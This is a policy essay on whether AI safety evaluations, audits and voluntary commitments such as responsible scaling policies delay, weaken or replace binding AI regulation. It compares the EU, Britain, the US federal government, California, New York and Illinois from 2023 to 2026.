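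Critics concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had fallen short of the pledge, but welcomed the programme because the company had started it voluntarily.

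These arrangements could create false assurance even if every finding is accurate. According to Reuters, AI companies have pitched outside evaluators as a way to advance safely without slowing development. People who hear "independent assessors" may imagine terms like METR's at Anthropic when the actual terms are closer to Transluce's at OpenAI. The evaluators have tried to prevent this by publishing their terms and, in Transluce's case, by saying that embedded assessments can't replace other oversight. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the practice "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

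## Whether evaluations and voluntary commitments take the place of regulation

A lawmaker who hears that independent experts are testing AI models may decide that a law can wait. This can happen even if the experts are competent, honest and free to publish. It is an example of substitution, in which people accept evaluation, or a voluntary promise based on it, in place of a stronger policy. Substitution can take three forms, each of which would leave different evidence.

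- *Delay:* legislators pass a law later than they otherwise would have, because they are waiting for test results or watching how companies' promises work out. The evidence would be a bill that had enough votes, with messages or minutes showing that its supporters held it back for this reason.
- *Weakening:* legislators pass the law with lighter duties. Successive drafts might show a limit set by the state turning into a duty to follow the company's own policy. Records of who asked for the change, and why, would show whether existing tests or promises were the argument for it.
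- *Replacement:* officials give up on a law because they think testing or promises already do its job. The evidence would be a plan that they abandoned for this reason and would otherwise have carried out.

Until a law passes, observers can't tell whether evaluations and voluntary commitments have delayed regulation or replaced it. Whether they have weakened it is harder to judge, because a law that copies a company's policy is weaker than one that sets its own limits but stronger than no law. Such a law is a loss only if legislators would otherwise have passed a stronger one.

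### Tests that come before standards

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026), information scholars at the University of Michigan, argue in detail that evaluations and voluntary commitments are taking the place of regulation. They focus mainly on technical standards, in which experts agree after long consultation on how to do something. Most standards are voluntary, which makes them soft law (rules without legal force), although statutes and courts sometimes refer to them.

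In other industries, people agree on a standard and then test whether products meet it. A standard for children's car seats, for example, specifies the crash a seat has to withstand, and a crash test checks whether a particular seat does. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI, the tests came first. A developer might publish a test of political bias and report that its model passed 95% of the questions, although nobody had agreed on what counts as bias or whether 95% is enough. New tests appear constantly, so a developer can also choose the ones that suit it.

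People nevertheless talk about these tests as if they were standards, and Abdu and Jacobs think this comparison gives the tests authority. Standards are seen as neutral, so the tests seem objective. Subject experts write standards, so a test of "safety" or "fairness" seems to measure what its name suggests. Standards are supposed to apply universally, so the tests seem to work equally well for every group of people.

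Abdu and Jacobs think the tests do not warrant this authority. The International Organization for Standardization has strict voting procedures, rules for balancing the interests of different groups and policies for handling objections. AI evaluations, by contrast, mostly come out one at a time, and their designers often work alone and pay little attention to conflicts of interest.

They argue that this shifts power. Decisions that regulators would have made become choices about test design, and specialists in fields such as civil rights and consumer protection lose influence to AI specialists, many of whom work for the companies. Abdu and Jacobs cite OpenAI's description of itself as "leading the way in safety", which covered child protection, bias and elections. A company that writes the tests in all these fields can appear qualified to decide what safety means in each.

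Abdu and Jacobs show that companies and governments talk this way. They also point out that standards bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), now treat developing evaluations as one of their main jobs. That is some evidence that evaluation is displacing the slower work of writing standards. Their evidence that evaluations replace regulation is much weaker, because they don't identify a law that officials dropped because of an evaluation.

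The argument also fits some tests better than others. Abdu and Jacobs discuss GPT-4's bar exam result and a leaderboard with boxes for "Ethics" and "Fairness" alongside the work of government institutes. A company that advertises its "fairness" score is claiming a kind of approval, but UK AISI refuses to call any system safe.

Abdu and Jacobs write that "governance by evaluation is not the problem" and expect good tests to be part of any lasting system. They do not think making evaluations more like standards would be enough, since companies have captured standards too, for instance by backing complicated ones that keep out competitors. They want policymakers to ensure that meaningful standards come before evaluations, and that the public has a say in both.

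This remedy would make it harder for a company to write the tests for its own models. But broad consultation is slow, and AI models change within months. Abdu and Jacobs do not say what should happen to new models while the standards bodies deliberate.

### What Amodei asked the Senate for

Abdu and Jacobs say that companies can use the comparison with standards to delay or defeat regulation. Their example is Dario Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. They quote him as saying that the science of testing AI was "in its infancy" compared with the testing of aircraft and cars, that it was therefore important to fund measurement, and concluding that such funding "makes these rigorous standards meaningful". They read him as establishing a need to delay regulation and invest in research instead.

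The full testimony does not support this. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, asked for an "urgent policy response" and made three recommendations, of which Abdu and Jacobs quote only the one about measurement. He also recommended a "testing and auditing regime" in which every new model would face "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. He wrote that legislation could go further than companies' voluntary commitments by making such tests mandatory for all models and requiring models to pass them before deployment. He hoped this would lead companies to compete on safety, but accepted that it might slow AI development substantially, and wrote that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome".

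The "rigorous standards" in his conclusion are standards he wanted America to impose on its own companies. He says so in the preceding sentence, which Abdu and Jacobs leave out. He also told the senators in person that "private action is not enough", according to *Transcript*, published by Hendrix (2023). BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that he urged them to pass legislation.

Abdu and Jacobs have a better case about who would hold authority. Amodei suggested that NIST oversee the process because its work focuses on measurement, and that the tests could also cover bias, misinformation, privacy and child safety. This would turn political questions about what is fair or harmful into technical ones, as Abdu and Jacobs fear. A senator who wanted to wait could also have quoted Amodei's remark about an infant science. His testimony shows only what he asked for in public that day, which may differ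 from what his company lobbied for later. But he was still calling for mandatory testing more than three years after testifying.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing and wanted it to lead to enforceable laws, also used voluntary commitments to support his case. Seven companies had made safety commitments at the White House a few days earlier. Blumenthal called them "unspecific and unenforceable", but said they showed that the goals were achievable and would not stifle innovation. This answered an objection that opponents of a bill would probably raise, though his remarks don't show that the commitments won any votes.

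Senator Josh Hawley was less hopeful, saying that in his time in the Senate there had been plenty of talk about regulating big technology companies but no movement to bring meaningful legislation to the floor. Given that record, Congress could easily fail to regulate AI even if evaluations did nothing to discourage regulation.

### The dispute over responsible scaling policies

The argument about substitution became much sharper after September 2023, when ARC Evals (now METR) published its proposal for responsible scaling policies (RSPs) and Anthropic became the first major AI company to adopt one. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), an index page on LessWrong, lists the main posts that followed. In the titles of their posts, Evan Hubinger called RSPs "pauses done right" and Siméon Campos called them "risk management done wrong".

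Paul Christiano, who had done much of the design work on RSPs, said in October that he didn't think a voluntary policy could substitute for a law, because some companies would never adopt one and those that did would probably lack adequate oversight. He also thought the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to volunteer.

Even so, he expected RSPs to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they made it harder. Legislators could learn from published policies what companies already did, which could justify requiring the same of everyone. The policies would also give officials something specific to improve, and make it more respectable to argue that AI needed serious precautions.

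Christiano acknowledged that he had little evidence. He was not a policy expert, and relied on his impression that people with more policy experience broadly agreed with him. He added that where he had seen people discuss RSPs, the most likely alternative was less action. If so, there was little for RSPs to replace.

Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, supported the same course in "We're Not Ready", another post on the list. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He had also spent months helping get RSPs adopted.

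Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his view of the risks, the world would pause AI development immediately. But he feared that a campaign for a pause would produce a partial one, which cautious developers would respect and reckless ones would evade. RSPs could appeal to people who disagreed about the size of the danger, because even those who expected none could agree to stop if tests revealed some.

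He recognised that RSPs might replace regulation, if governments refrained from regulating, or weaken it, if governments wrote RSPs into law and left out anything more ambitious. He thought this risk was fairly low. If political support for regulation was strong, legislators would treat the industry's policies as a minimum. If support was weak, having conditional pauses in the industry's own standards would be a major benefit.

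This reasoning assumes that RSPs do not affect how much support there is for regulation. If they reassure people who would otherwise have demanded a law, they could turn strong support into weak support. Karnofsky, who has a stake in two AI companies, did say that regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than companies' own rules, a position that does not obviously serve his interests.

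### A warning that METR added later

ARC Evals, now METR, introduced its original proposal for RSPs in *Responsible scaling practices*. The introduction called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" and a "pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. It mentioned that experience with RSPs could help future regulation, but it did not include METR's best-known statement that RSPs are not enough.

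METR revised the introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* on 26 October 2023, after readers worried that METR would seem to be presenting RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. The current version says that "voluntary commitments will be insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". It describes RSPs as "a first step safety-concerned labs could take themselves, rather than designed for policymakers", and says METR does not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future".

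In *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, Alfour quotes the phrase about a "first step" as evidence that METR is too close to the companies, but he leaves out the rest of that sentence and the one before it. A reader who sees only his quotation could easily conclude that METR was content to leave policymakers out, when the full passage makes nearly the opposite point.

The revision would have been better evidence for Alfour's argument. METR added the warning only after readers complained, so the original wording had apparently allowed the misunderstanding he worries about. Politicians were also paying attention to RSPs, whoever METR had designed them for. METR's notes link to public discussions of responsible scaling by a Californian state senator and Britain's technology secretary. This makes the risk that RSPs take the place of regulation more than hypothetical, though it doesn't show that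 any politician gave up on a law because of them.

### The critics of RSPs

Campos objected that METR's general framework was separate from the policies that companies adopted. The framework allowed for ambitious commitments, but a company could adopt weak ones and still say it had an RSP. In a reply to Karnofsky, he complained that supporters answered criticism by pointing to an idealised RSP that nobody had specified. If legislators made the same mistake, they might copy a company's weak policy while believing they had adopted METR's stronger framework.

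A reader who replied to Christiano went further, arguing that Anthropic had invented its own way of managing risk and ignored more comprehensive methods that already existed. If AI companies then persuaded governments to enforce the companies' approach, the reader argued, this would be regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Meanwhile, the reader expected RSPs to make people feel safer and distract them from other policies.

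Another reader challenged the assumption that the alternative to RSPs was inaction, citing surveys in which much of the public seemed to support a strongly enforced global pause. But that support may fall once people face the economic costs. Karnofsky's ideal pause would also have stopped production of some computer chips, and another participant doubted that voters would accept the resulting job losses and fall in share prices.

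Much of the disagreement is about how much the voluntary policies reduce risk by themselves. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% with no precautions and 1% with a good law, and there is a 40% chance of getting the law without RSPs. The overall risk without RSPs is then 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.4%.

If RSPs cut the risk without a law from 10% to 8%, the overall risk is 8% − 7% × *q*, where *q* is the chance of getting the law once companies have RSPs. RSPs are harmful on balance if they reduce the chance of getting the law from 40% to less than about 23%. If they instead cut the risk without a law to 5%, they are beneficial even if they make the law impossible.

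Christiano thought a very good RSP, well implemented, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. On these numbers, that would be as good as the law, so he could accept a large drop in the chance of a law in exchange for such RSPs. Someone who thinks real RSPs change very little should worry about even a small drop. The 2023 posts offered almost no evidence of how much RSPs reduce risk or make a law less likely, because companies had only just begun to adopt them.

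### Waiting for a clear sign of danger

Under METR's 2023 proposal, a careful company whose rivals refused to slow down could continue its own work only after trying everything else, including "advocating intensively for regulatory action". It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

The plan depends on the danger becoming clear at some moment. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Karnofsky, who had by then joined the company and led the revision of its policy, wrote that the original language was based on overestimates of how much capability tests would reveal about risk and how willing policymakers would be to assume that AI was dangerous until someone proved it safe.

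Karnofsky gave an example from Anthropic's own work. In May 2025 the company adopted stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, despite considerable effort, including a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for a campaign for global action to succeed.

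Evaluations can unintentionally delay a law, because officials who agree to act once tests show danger may wait for years while the results remain ambiguous. Anthropic's experience shows that the ambiguity can last, though not that any government was waiting for its results.

In the discussion of Karnofsky's 2026 post, one critic concluded that the safety community should largely give up on conditional commitments. The critic argued that governments had shown more interest in direct rules, such as limits based on computing power, than in rules that depend on test results. Someone who disagreed doubted that a pause was politically achievable in 2023 and became impossible because people postponed it. They also pointed out that evaluations were popular before anyone proposed conditional commitments, so the commitments did not explain why so many people went into testing.

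### Whether a law has to wait for working tests

Practitioners also argue that evaluation has to come before a law, because legislators can hardly require tests that nobody knows how to run. A reader who replied to *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Another reader said that lawmakers find it convenient if the means of enforcement already exist. Once organisations such as METR have staff and methods, a law mainly has to require cooperation with them.

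METR similarly expected that people who had put RSPs into practice would become valuable to future regulators, and that outsiders would probably demand higher standards than companies had set for themselves. People with that experience may prove more useful than the tests, because a law that named a particular test could soon be out of date. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, broke into UK AISI's hardest simulated network in the year the institute had designed it for.

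The main objection is that a law can create the tests it needs. Legislators could set up an agency with broad powers, like the FDA, and let it work out the technical details. The reader who described the chicken-and-egg problem accepted this, but thought such an agency would need more political support and might become a slow bureaucracy that achieved little.

American drug law partly supports the objection. The 1962 law led many companies to set up controlled trials, but the method already existed, so Congress was not relying on a future invention.

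The European Union's AI Act is a closer comparison. It is binding, but Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, were still working out how evaluations could provide meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. Campos co-wrote the paper, so it is possible to oppose RSPs and still support evaluation under a binding law. The Act shows that legislators can pass a law before evaluation methods are settled, but not that the resulting tests will work well.

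Casper and colleagues favour process rules, such as a duty to report risks. These rules hardly depend on capability tests, so immature testing is a poor reason to delay the rules.

The case for delay is stronger when a rule depends on a precise measurement, but even then a legislature could pass much of the law before the measurement is ready. It could forbid companies to release a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, let an agency decide how to measure that help, and require companies to give the agency access. The law would still need a default for inconclusive results.

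## What happened to AI law where evaluation grew, 2023 to 2026

If evaluation takes the place of law, governments that built up testing after 2023 should have passed fewer or weaker laws than governments that did not. By December 2026, enough governments had acted or declined to act to allow a rough comparison. The table covers the European Union, Britain, the US federal government and three American states with laws on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models).

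| Government | Public testing body | Binding law on frontier models | Testing required by that law |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office, which also hires outside evaluators | AI Act, with duties since August 2025 and enforcement since August 2026 | Developers must test their models; a code of practice adds outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Britain | UK AISI | None | None |
| US federal government | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None | None |
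| California | None of its own | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers follow and publish their own framework; no outside audit |
| New York | None of its own | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much like California's; no outside audit |
| Illinois | None of its own | SB 315, from January 2027 | Much like California's, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 |

An audit differs somewhat from an evaluation because an auditor checks whether a company has followed a law or its own policy, and may do so by reading records without testing a model.

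### The European Union legislated first

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, almost two years before ARC tested GPT-4. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce any serious risks they find. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to run its own evaluations, ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a developer that refuses.

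In March 2026, Alfour claimed that no regulation forces developers to act on test results. This was legally wrong, because the EU AI Act's duties already applied, but nearly right in practice, because nobody could yet enforce them. Apollo Research had assumed in 2023 that regulation would require action after a worrying result, and by the end of 2026 the Act came closer to this than any American law. The Commission had then had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to tell how firmly it will use them.

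The Act's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Its safety chapter calls for independent outsiders to evaluate a model in addition to the developer's own tests. A developer can skip this if it can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

Alfour's advice is to stop funding evaluators. If evaluation groups closed as a result, developers could use the exception for a failed search more often, and outside testing in Europe would shrink without any change to the rules.

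### Britain built an institute first

In an October 2023 speech, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that the government would not rush to regulate AI. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and said that the government was instead building the ability to evaluate models. Because Sunak led the government, his speech is strong evidence that it offered testing as an alternative to legislation.

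It is weaker evidence that testing caused the delay, because Sunak also said he was holding back on principle and wanted to encourage innovation.

Labour, then in opposition, promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, even though the institute was already testing those models. Labour won the election, but more than two years later it had not introduced a bill to do this. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for wide-ranging AI legislation and a single regulator.

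UK AISI already existed when Labour made its promise, so the institute's existence alone can't explain why Labour failed to keep it. A wish to attract investment or stay close to Washington could. Officials' advice to ministers about the missing bill would be much better evidence than the timing, since it would show whether anyone used the institute's work as a reason to wait.

### How California's bills lost their audits

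Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's first frontier AI law, a year after vetoing SB 1047. The *California Tech Legislation Roundup* from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called SB 53 a "pared down version" of the vetoed bill. The law requires developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report risks.

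An earlier version of SB 53 went further, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). It would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety protocol, and the state's attorney general would have received the results. The analysis also describes other bills that lost their audit requirements, including one on companion chatbots, which became law without outside audits, and one on AI in health care. As of July 2026, the committee found no audit requirement for AI systems in California law.

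Similarly, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing Colorado over the original act at the time.

These cases fit poorly with the theory of substitution, which holds that evaluation is an easy concession that lets legislators avoid stronger duties. If that were so, legislators would have kept the evaluation and dropped something else, but in SB 53 they kept publication and incident reporting and dropped the audit. Alfour could answer that *voluntary* testing is the easy concession, and that compulsory audits are among the stronger policies it displaces. That would be consistent, but compulsory audits need auditors, and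 he wants people to stop funding the organisations that could supply them.

The committee concluded that audit requirements kept failing mainly because there was no framework for deciding who could audit and how, rather than because of a lack of interest in auditing. The California Chamber of Commerce, the trade association TechNet and two other industry groups had written that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent", with no standards for the audits or for the auditors' conduct.

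On this account, compulsory evaluation failed because there was too little evaluation, which is the chicken-and-egg problem that readers had put to Alfour. But the industry groups had an interest in delay, and they made the complaint in a letter opposing AB 1405, a bill to create a register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, another trade group, opposed both AB 1405 and its companion, SB 813, because national and international standards were still developing. If a legislature accepted both objections, it could neither require audits before standards existed nor help create those standards.

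Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026. From 2029, anyone who performs an audit needed to comply with California's AI laws must be on the register. The rules address some of the conflicts of interest that Alfour complained about. An auditor can't assess its own earlier work or take a job where a financial or employment tie would likely affect its judgement. It also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the past 12 months, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The rules would not bar a former employee who left several years ago, and they do not mention friendships.

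Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, cited the weakness of companies' own testing as her reason for the bill. "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework", she said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, instead cited Washington, which he called "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks, and said his bill carried out a main recommendation of the governor's expert panel on AI, in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

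Newsom had announced that expert work when he vetoed SB 1047. His demand for evidence delayed California's first frontier AI law by a year rather than indefinitely. That law imposed lighter duties than SB 1047 would have, and a year later the state also had a law on outside assessment.

### SB 813 as an alternative to lawsuits

The first version of SB 813 was a direct attempt to let outside assessment replace existing law. Californians can normally sue a company whose carelessness injures them. Under the March 2025 draft, private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models and applications. If a certified product then injured someone or damaged property, the company could have used the certificate as an affirmative defence. This would have defeated the claim even if the company had been negligent, unless the claim was for intentional misconduct.

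The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this as "near total immunity". The committee gave the example of a company that bought certified software for driverless cars, noticed serious safety problems, and put the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have sued the company or the developer. The committee also thought that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards.

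McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken due care, but the injured person could have challenged this with evidence. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations considered that version in May 2025 (*SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025), and the bill stalled there later that month, according to Plural Policy's legislative record. When the bill returned in January 2026, it added a state commission to oversee assessment, but the provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) no longer included legal protection for developers. A cost estimate in the same document still mentioned the presumption, but it also used the bill's old terms, so it was probably left over from 2025.

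The text Newsom signed, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither the defence nor the presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's assessment of it under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

An example shows why the wording matters. Suppose a developer with a certified model could spend another $2 million on safety to reduce the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%. If the developer would have to pay for the accident, the precaution is worth buying because it saves $3 million on average. Suppose also that the presumption would have halved the developer's expected payments.

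| Version of SB 813 | Effect of passing an assessment | Average saving from the $2 million precaution |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeats the claim | $0 |
| May 2025 | Court presumes reasonable care | $1.5 million |
| Signed, September 2026 | Court may take it into account | Close to $3 million |

The developer would have a financial reason to take the precaution only under the signed version. In this example, the certifier does not already require it. A strict certifier could require it under any of the three versions, so under the early drafts, safety would have depended heavily on how strict the certifiers were.

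The supporters also had a reasonable argument. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed a voluntary process that would reward early action instead of relying on litigation. Lawsuits mostly come after the harm, and they are a weak deterrent to the worst accidents because a company can't pay more than it owns. An assessment before release might prevent an accident too large for the company to pay for. But this is a reason to have assessments as well as liability, and it doesn't justify giving a company immunity for smaller accidents that it could pay for.

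The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. It told the Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of bodies were qualified, including itself. The bill would have given companies a strong reason to buy Fathom's services, at the expense of people injured by the companies' products. This supports Alfour's suspicion about evaluators' incentives, although Fathom was not one of the organisations he criticised.

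Two industry groups, the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed even the March 2025 version, which included the immunity. They objected to unclear criteria and to creating new bodies when established standards organisations already existed. Lawyers for injured consumers and groups concerned with children and technology opposed it because of the immunity.

The signed clause may change little, because courts can already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025. The law also doesn't require anyone to have an audit. Still, lawyers advised on Mondaq that an audit could help reduce developers' liability.

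Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered the state to bring forward some deadlines in both laws by about a year. According to Mondaq, his order also raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier AI companies. By then, California had also adopted one compulsory audit. SB 1119, signed on 10 September, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

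### Illinois required audits before the auditors were ready

Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act imposes transparency, safety and reporting duties but doesn't require a yearly outside audit. Illinois took most of its law, SB 315, from these two and added the audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026 "despite strong opposition by the Trump administration" to state AI laws, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

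From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent third-party auditor each year. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material departures from it and assess the company's internal controls. The attorney general can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

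Illinois had no more auditors than California did. It dealt with the shortage by setting a deadline eighteen months away, which gives companies and auditors time to prepare and auditors a reason to expect customers. Its approach weakens the claim that a legislature has to wait for working evaluations, but nobody will know before 2028 whether the audits are good.

The audit also gives Apollo Research only part of what it wanted. It makes outside scrutiny compulsory, but the developer still writes the framework that the auditor uses. A company with a weak framework could pass, and a model could turn out to be dangerous without the company having broken any promise. A law that set the danger threshold, or let a regulator set it, would solve this problem.

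OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill. They may have expected the audit to be a small burden. They may also have wanted a law that held their rivals to the same practice, since large companies already publish frameworks and admit some outside evaluators. Either way, they did not argue that their existing use of evaluators made an audit law unnecessary.

### Washington's testing centre and its bills

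The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden without formal authorisation from Congress. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Commerce Department told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

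A government testing body thus took on the job of resisting some laws. This is a serious concern for evaluators who expect public testing capacity to make later regulation easier, because a new administration can redirect an institute if no statute protects its purpose. The change followed an election, though, not a test result.

The administration and its allies also tried to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach a similar measure to a defence bill failed as well. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

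Congress then considered combining evaluation with limits on the states. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required the largest developers to let licensed auditors check them every six months, with access to their records, staff and systems. Developers could have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

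The draft required evaluations in exchange for limits on other regulation. Its audit requirements were stronger than those in the Illinois law, since audits would have been twice as frequent and fines potentially far larger. Whether the draft would have been stronger overall depends on what the states would have passed in those three years. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who said states had been a "backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled and called restricting them a "generational mistake".

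Obernolte and Trahan introduced a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Its limit on the states was narrower but directly affected evaluation, because it would have barred them from imposing new duties on developers concerning third-party audits, risk transparency or incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats had won control of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would let more protective state laws stand. She had not yet released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

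In December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, was still arguing against a three-year limit. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He had withdrawn his own bill on safety protocols and incident reporting earlier in the year and planned to bring it back.

The White House preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that cannot be enforced in court. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and use outside auditors. Mondaq contrasted this federal preference for self-regulation with the bills Newsom was signing in the same weeks.

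The accord is close to what critics of voluntary evaluation fear, because a government that opposed state regulation endorsed outside audits without legal force. But Trump had ordered his lawyers to challenge state laws nine months earlier, so the accord probably didn't stop a law that he would otherwise have supported. It could still delay the FRONTIER Act if opponents in Congress cite it as evidence that companies already accept audits. The debates of 2027 should show whether members make that argument.

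### What evaluators did in lawmaking

Legislators would have a reason to see evaluators as allies if evaluators regularly supported binding laws. The evidence from SB 813 is mixed. The supporters registered for its July 2026 hearing included Fathom and the algorithm auditing company Eticas. METR and Apollo Research were not listed as supporters or opponents, although the bill would have created official standards for work like theirs.

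The evaluators' absence from the list is slight evidence for Alfour's view that they don't press for regulation. But the list covers one bill in one state, and METR advises the EU's AI Office on applying a law with much wider reach. A non-profit with few staff may reasonably leave a Californian register of auditors to others. Evaluators may also have advised legislators without registering a position. The list doesn't support Alfour's suggestion that evaluators sometimes side with companies against regulation, since the opponents it names were trade and business associations.

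Advocacy groups did more of the visible work on the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI supported it, writing that there were no consistent requirements for safety testing and no reliable standards for who should do it. Encode supported it only on condition that the legislature could appoint some members of the proposed commission, and McNerney accepted the change. The bill became law without the commission.

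The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued for audits using examples from before the current generation of AI. An audit in the 1980s found that American Airlines' booking program listed the airline's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. Congress investigated, and regulation followed. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found racial bias in software that predicts reoffending, and in 2020 Twitter users found that an image-cropping tool favoured white faces.

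In the airline case, an outside test contributed to a binding rule, as evaluators hope their tests will. But the conditions were favourable, because the company admitted and even defended what the program did, and anyone could understand why it was unfair. A result suggesting that a model might help with a cyberattack leaves much more room for argument about how serious the danger is.

The committee also quoted developers at length. In 2024 Anthropic expected the law to eventually require some outside testing, but said it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" and proposed to learn by trying out a testing regime. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here". He wanted qualified third parties to test models above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate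 the others. He also wanted the authorities to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards.

Anthropic's earlier position could have encouraged legislators to wait for the science, while its later position gave the committee an argument for acting. The company attributed the change to growing risks and did not say that the tests had become good enough.

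### Whether the pattern supports Alfour

At first sight, there is a link between having a testing institute and not having a frontier law. Of the six governments in the table, only Britain and the US federal government had dedicated testing institutes by 2024, and only those two have no frontier law. If four of the six governments had been picked at random to have laws, the chance of leaving out exactly these two would be 1 in 15, or about 7%, because there are 15 ways to choose two governments out of six.

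The calculation wrongly assumes that each government decided independently. Illinois modelled its act largely on the laws of California and New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the three states count as one case, only four cases remain, and the chance rises to 1 in 6. The result also depends on treating the EU as a government without a testing institute. The EU's AI Office can evaluate models itself, and if it counts as a testing body, the EU is one of three governments that test and has the most demanding law in the table.

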